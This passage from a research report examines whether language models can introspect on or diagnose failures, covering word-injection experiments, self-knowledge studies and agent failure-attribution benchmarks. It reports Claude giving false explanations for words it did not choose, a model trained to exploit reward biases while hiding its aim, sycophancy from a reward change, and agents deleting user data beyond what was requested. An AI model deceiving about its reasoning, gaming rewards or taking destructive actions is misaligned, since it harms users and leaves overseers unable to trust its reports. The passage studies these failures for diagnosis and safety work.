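The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" did not fit. To test whether it was doing more than that, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply. Claude then became more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. This suggests that Claude was partly relying on a trace of what it had been about to say.

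Claude also made up reasons for the word it now accepted, which the experimenter had chosen. In one example it withdrew its reason because it was so strange, but in another it confidently defended a plausible one. The same method therefore shows that a model can have some access to its own earlier calculations and still easily give a false explanation of what it wrote.

### Whether a similar model would know as much

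Song and colleagues were sceptical that models have special knowledge of themselves. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can measure a model's preference directly by checking which sentence it gives a higher probability. They then asked the models in words which sentence was better and compared the answers with the measured preferences.

Song and colleagues also compared each model's stated preferences with the probabilities of other models. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model with special access to itself should describe its own probabilities better than those of the other model in such a pair. They found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. In the grammar test, the correlation between stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came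 from the same model.

The models judged grammar better than chance, so misunderstanding the questions cannot alone explain the result. The result also held for word prediction, even with random sequences of words, which have no correct continuation for the models to agree on. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found self-knowledge in other settings, such as larger closed models.

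Binder and colleagues had reached a more positive conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models given the same training data did. Song and colleagues object that this comparison did not control for how similar the models were, so the advantage may reflect general differences between them. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could make the prediction by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which would not require knowing why it would answer that way.

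Lindsey's experiment with inserted words is harder to explain by similarity alone, because changing Claude's earlier activations changed its later account. It does not directly contradict Song and colleagues' results, since Lindsey tested different models on a different task. Together, the studies are consistent with a narrow kind of self-knowledge that a model uses only in some situations.

### From planted causes to documented failures

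| Documented cause | Closest planted cause | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that favoured approval or goblins | Training to exploit a reward model's biases | Researchers had also trained the model to hide its aim |
| Claude Code's length limits | Hints in questions | A hint can change one answer outright; the limits slightly lowered average quality |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | Shortened reasoning text | Researchers measured the effect on answers |
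| Stray Thai characters in English text | Words inserted into the model's reply | The experimenter drew attention to the word |
| Loss of the most probable token | Words inserted into the model's reply | The replacement in a real failure could be quite plausible |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | None in these experiments | No planted cause degraded a whole session |

The preference weights that Plunkett and colleagues planted describe how a model chooses. They differ from the weights in the reward change behind ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI used to score the model's answers during training.

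The experiment closest to the deleted history in Claude Code is one by Lanham and colleagues, which Young describes. They shortened Claude models' reasoning or added mistakes to it to see how much the final answers depended on that text. This measures the damage from missing reasoning but does not test whether the model can tell that something is missing. The inserted words are also relevant, because Claude sometimes defended a word with a reason that had played no part in its selection.

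The experiment with inserted words is also the most similar to a serving fault. A random word like "bread" is more like the stray Thai greeting than a dropped token, which might only turn "return total" into "return result". Song and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect a model to report accurately how probable each word was.

Researchers could test this by removing the most probable token at random in half of a large set of conversations, then asking the model whether its words had come out as intended. For misrouting, they could send half the conversations to a server with the wrong configuration and ask the model whether anything had changed. To show useful knowledge of the fault, the model would have to report problems more often in the affected half and tell the two halves apart more accurately than a separate copy that had only read the transcripts.

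## Tests of models diagnosing failures from logs and code

A model with no record of why something failed may still find the cause if given the evidence. An engineer or another model can then repeat the diagnosis with the same material. Anthropic tried this on a small scale with the Claude Code bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning.

### One bug and two reviewers

Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that had introduced the bug. Given the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

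The extra repositories probably mattered because the bug involved the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, Anthropic's API and the reasoning feature, which a reviewer who saw only one of these parts could have missed. Anthropic did not report whether Opus 4.7 also found the bug without the extra code, but it is now adding support for more repositories in its reviews.

This was ordinary code review, which any capable model could attempt, including one from another company. The test also covered only one bug. If two reviewers each independently catch half of all such bugs, there is a 25% chance that the newer one catches a particular bug and the older one misses it. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or how often each model flagged harmless code. An engineer would need that false-alarm rate too, because a reviewer that flags everything will also flag the real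 bug.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues' framework for investigating incidents divides the records that can help identify causes into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table groups the main items and shows who can normally obtain them for a chat or coding product.

| Record | Model in the conversation | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
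| Prompts, replies and tool results | What remains in the context window | Most of the conversation, but often not the system prompt | Yes, until deletion |
| Reasoning text | Often, unless the harness removes it | Sometimes, or only a summary | Usually |
| Logs from filters and other parts of the harness | No | Some, if the software runs on the user's computer | Yes |
| Exact version, temperature and random seed | At most a version name | Usually a version name | Yes |
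| Change logs and internal documentation | Public pages, if it can search | Public pages | Yes |
| Permissions and the state of tools | What its commands reveal | Yes, for the user's own accounts and files | Yes, for tools it supplies |
| Access for rerunning the same system | No | Only approximately | Yes |

Any party in this table may lack some of the evidence. If a user connects an agent to a database at another company, that company holds the access logs and the backups, as Railway did when an agent deleted PocketOS's data.

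Developers also delete old records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A customer who discovered damage after two months might therefore have had more of the evidence than the developer. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation requires them.

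### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

Most tests of diagnosis from logs use failed agent runs. A model reads the log and names the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

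Those scores are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on runs from the same dataset. In the short, automatically generated runs, which average 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step 52% of the time and Opus 5 did so 51% of the time. In the longer, hand-crafted runs, which average 29 steps, Opus 4.8 did best with 39%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of these longer runs but the right step in only 36%.

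The percentages imply that the test had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single run on the long ones. The large commercial models found the step in 25–39% of the long runs, and the small open models found it in at most 11%. That seems a bigger difference than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they describe the commercial models as only modestly better on these runs.

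Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from the small models' activations. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe was right in 48% of the short runs, whereas the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. They conclude that the models contain information that their answers don't reflect. That would resemble the results with introspection adapters, but the probe learned from labelled examples and could partly have learned where mistakes in this dataset tend to occur.

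Other researchers plant the errors themselves so that they know where each one is. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the start of a successful run exactly, then inject one error. They keep the run only if the error makes it fail, according to *ReCast* (2026), a paper on a method for the same task. This produced 12,326 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already score close to the maximum on them.

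Long runs with natural mistakes are much harder to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 of them, averaging 156 steps. Half the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the original mistake. In one, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected an error in the food and activity budget but left the hotel total unchanged, so the log contains a correction unrelated to the failure.

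On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17% of the time when it read the whole log in one prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues then had it summarise the log in segments, retrieve the original text of suspicious steps, and check whether an earlier instruction already contained the mistake. This raised its score to 30%, and Kimi K3 reached 31.5% with the same method. Part of the gain may come from additional computation, because the methods did not all have the same budget.

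People also find this task difficult. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the labels became the answer key, but a model that chooses a different step from the key may still have chosen one that a careful person would have.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the cause. Zhang, Feng and colleagues look for the earliest decisive mistake that nobody repaired, so they blame the step that recorded the wrong hotel price. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was explicitly assigned to check prices, they would blame the check that missed the error. Both steps contribute to the failure, and an engineer would probably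 want to fix both. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several correct answers for one run.

### Measurements from ordinary software

Engineers investigating an outage usually work from telemetry, the data that running software records about itself. It includes log messages, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one service to another. OpenRCA, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a model can find the root cause of a software failure from this data. Its three datasets are Market, Telecom and Bank.

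Half an hour of this telemetry takes up about 2 gigabytes, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). This is far too much for a context window, so the benchmark's agent writes and runs code to search the files. The agent often did not examine every file and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. To separate the search from the reasoning, that study extracted the evidence once and gave the same evidence to every system it compared. *EviRCA* (2026) also treats search and reasoning as separate tasks.

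Choosing the first anomaly as the cause is risky because, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) explains, one fault in a cloud system can spread through many components. Suppose a routine backup raises disk activity at 10:01, a bad configuration slows the database at 10:02, and payments start to fail at 10:03. The configuration is the cause, but the backup is the earliest anomaly and the payment errors are the most visible. An agent that stops after reading the disk metrics could write a convincing report that wrongly blames the backup.

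People can make the opposite mistake and overlook a coincidence that matters, as Anthropic's staff at first did with the load-balancing change of August 2025. When two events coincide, a possible link is worth investigating, but the timing alone does not show whether one caused the other.

### A deleted file, with three sets of records

Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much additional records help a model diagnose failures, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With only the agents' outputs, the model found the decisive step in 17% of runs. When it could also read the agents' inputs, their configuration and the design of the system, it found the step in 30%. When it could rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the step in 33%, or about seven more runs. The study included models that are no longer current, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so the differences between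 conditions are more informative than the scores.

An invented case shows where such differences come from. On Thursday, a user asks a coding agent to free disk space in a project, and the agent replies that it has removed old exports. On Friday, customers.csv is missing, and the user asks a model, "Why is customers.csv gone?"

| Records given to the model | What it can find | What remains open |
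|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The request did not name any files to keep; the agent reported deleting something | Whether the agent deleted this file |
| Also the tool log | A command deleted everything in "exports" older than 30 days, including customers.csv; the agent had not checked whether anything used the file | Why the agent had access, and why nothing stopped the command |
| Also permissions and deployment history | The agent got write access on Tuesday; on Wednesday an update removed a confirmation step and added the instruction "avoid unnecessary questions" | How much each change contributed |

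With only the conversation, the model could plausibly answer that the agent mistook the file for temporary data, but this would be a guess, since a colleague might have deleted it. The tool log rules out deletion by a colleague and shows that the agent selected files by age. From the third set of records, the model can identify conditions that the agent's own confession would probably have omitted, as the Replit agent's did.

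It still doesn't show how much each condition mattered. The write access is the easiest to test, because an engineer can run the same command on a copy of the folder with the old permissions and see it fail. But the agent might then have tried another way. A confirmation step would have saved the file only if the user had read the message and refused.

To measure the new instruction's effect, the engineer restores the folder and the conversation to the moment before the command, then runs the agent 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 14 runs with the instruction (70%) and in 6 without it (30%). The instruction then appears to make the deletion more likely, but the agent sometimes deletes the file without it.

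If we also assume that the instruction never prevents a deletion, we can estimate how often a deletion depended on it:

(0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The chance that customers.csv would have survived without the instruction is then about 57%, though this estimate is rough because there were only 20 runs on each side. A model that had read all the records but run no test would have had no basis for any figure, and might have blamed Wednesday's update because it was the most recent change.

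### What a rerun can settle

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier classification of agent failures, according to which failures to verify work "appear frequently even in successful runs". A model that reads only failed runs can find a missing check in many of them and wrongly conclude that the missing checks explain the failures.

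In their own analysis of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks in a benchmark reached the agent through responses from online services. This high share does not by itself show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. It could simply reflect how the benchmark's designers built it, since 84.6% of its labelled tasks used that route.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore a saved state, change only the suspected part of the agent's history, and let the agent continue. They cite an experiment of this kind in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. This suggests that a model may diagnose a log better when it reads the log as somebody else's work.

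*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a diagnosis by editing the plan or a message at the suspected step and resuming the run. In two sets of tasks, this turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes. Because agents do not behave identically each time, a success supports the diagnosis only if the same run usually fails again without the edit.

The restored state can also be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from copies. They used a fixed program instead of a model so that its choices could not vary by chance. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed.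 When they restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

The final grades were the same in every condition, so this error would not have changed the measured success rate. It could matter to someone investigating why a particular run failed. In the missing-file case, the agent might have tried a narrower command first and turned to the broad one only because of a network error. A replay without the network error would never reach the deletion, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

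Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for models that a company runs on its own servers. A customer can still compare how often such a model fails over many runs with and without a suspected cause, as long as the company has not changed the model in the meantime.
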